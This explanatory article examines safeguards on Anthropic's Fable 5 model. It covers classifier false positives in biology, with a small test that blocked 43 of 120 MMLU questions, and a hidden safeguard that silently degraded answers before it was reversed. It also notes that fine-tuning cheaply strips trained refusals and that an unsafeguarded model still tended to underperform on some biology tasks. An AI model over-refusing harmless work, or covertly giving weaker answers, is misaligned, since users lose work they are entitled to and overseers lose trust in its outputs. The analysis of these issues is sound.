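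Rules can be loosened in the same way. Anthropic launched with a broad biology classifier, which avoided a delay of weeks or months, and narrowed it in August. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes a later change that lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities but not develop exploits for them. Together with a more precise classifier, the change was expected to reduce cybersecurity interventions by around 60% per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool.

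### Complaints about false positives

Until those revisions, many harmless requests went to the older model. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a switch to that model.

In a small test by seconds0, the blocking was concentrated in certain subjects. The test put 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an academic benchmark, to the model, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked no questions in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics, but it blocked 11 of the 15 in virology and all 15 in high school biology. With only 15 questions, the true rate for high school biology could plausibly be as low as 82%.

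Anthropic's own report that safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions is compatible with this. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so an average over all users doesn't show what biologists experienced. An average would also fail to show how a trained constraint affected them, and the developer would find that constraint harder to fix without affecting everyone else.

Opus can usually answer a harmless question, but the switch is still a nuisance. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block. It also says that Anthropic now charges customers for requests that the biology, distillation and AI development classifiers block before any output appears. Anthropic made this change to disrupt coordinated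 attacks on its safeguards and chose the categories with the fewest false positives, but customers now pay when a harmless request is blocked this way.

### The safeguard that users could not see

The strongest objections concerned a fourth safeguard, against helping other companies develop frontier language models. According to the system card's original wording, reproduced in Willison (2026), this safeguard would make Fable 5's answers less effective without switching to another model or notifying the user. It would do this through changes to the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to the model's activations as it runs) or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights. Anthropic was thus prepared to use a trained component as a run-time safeguard, switched on only for certain requests.

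Anthropic's reason for the restriction was that rival developers might use Claude to build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. It estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). There is also a tactical argument for secrecy, since visible blocks help attackers refine their requests.

Critics objected more to the secrecy than to the number. According to Understanding AI, they feared that academics could no longer benchmark the model reliably, and the researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* likewise blames the hidden filter for the damage. It says Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using the visible filters, though they could be frustrating.

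Anthropic backed down on the evening of June 10, a day after launch. According to the June 11 entry in its system card's changelog, requests of this kind now trigger a visible switch to an Opus model, as happens with the other safeguards.

Besides their moral objection, the critics pointed out that users cannot tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mistake, so they cannot report false positives. Anthropic would have lost the kind of feedback that helps it narrow its visible filters. A constraint in the weights can be just as hard to see, because a model that has learned to do worse on a subject leaves no log entry. Developers who train a restriction should therefore train the model to say when it is declining, and test that it does.

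### Whoever holds the weights

Filters on a developer's servers have no effect on a copy of the model run from published or stolen weights. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card that a sophisticated, well-resourced state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights.

Trained refusals are copied along with the weights, but they are not durable. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly shown that further training can remove most of a model's refusals at a tiny fraction of the original training cost, while leaving its abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can also weaken them by accident. This is probably because safety training mainly changes which abilities a model uses. The knowledge behind a refused answer is still there, so the model has little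 to relearn.

Removal is not always complete, however. For its own risk tests, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without the safeguards against harmful requests. It still showed some tendency to consider refusing or to underperform on a small fraction of dual-use or harmful biology tasks. These tendencies can distort a developer's measurements, but they would not protect against someone determined to get an answer.

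Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data lasts longer than ordinary safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about dual-use biology from the data before training their models. The models withstood far more hostile retraining than models with ordinary safeguards, with no apparent loss of unrelated abilities. They could still use the missing information if a prompt supplied it, so filtering works best alongside other defenses. Filtering also has to happen before the model is trained, and it suits only knowledge that hardly any user needs. A developer could not use it, for example, to remove the idea of investment advice from a bank's chatbot.

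A publisher of open weights should still train refusals into the model, because most people who download a model never try to alter its behavior and so keep the refusals by default. But the publisher has to assume that every trained refusal will fail against the few who do try, and decide whether to release the weights on that basis.
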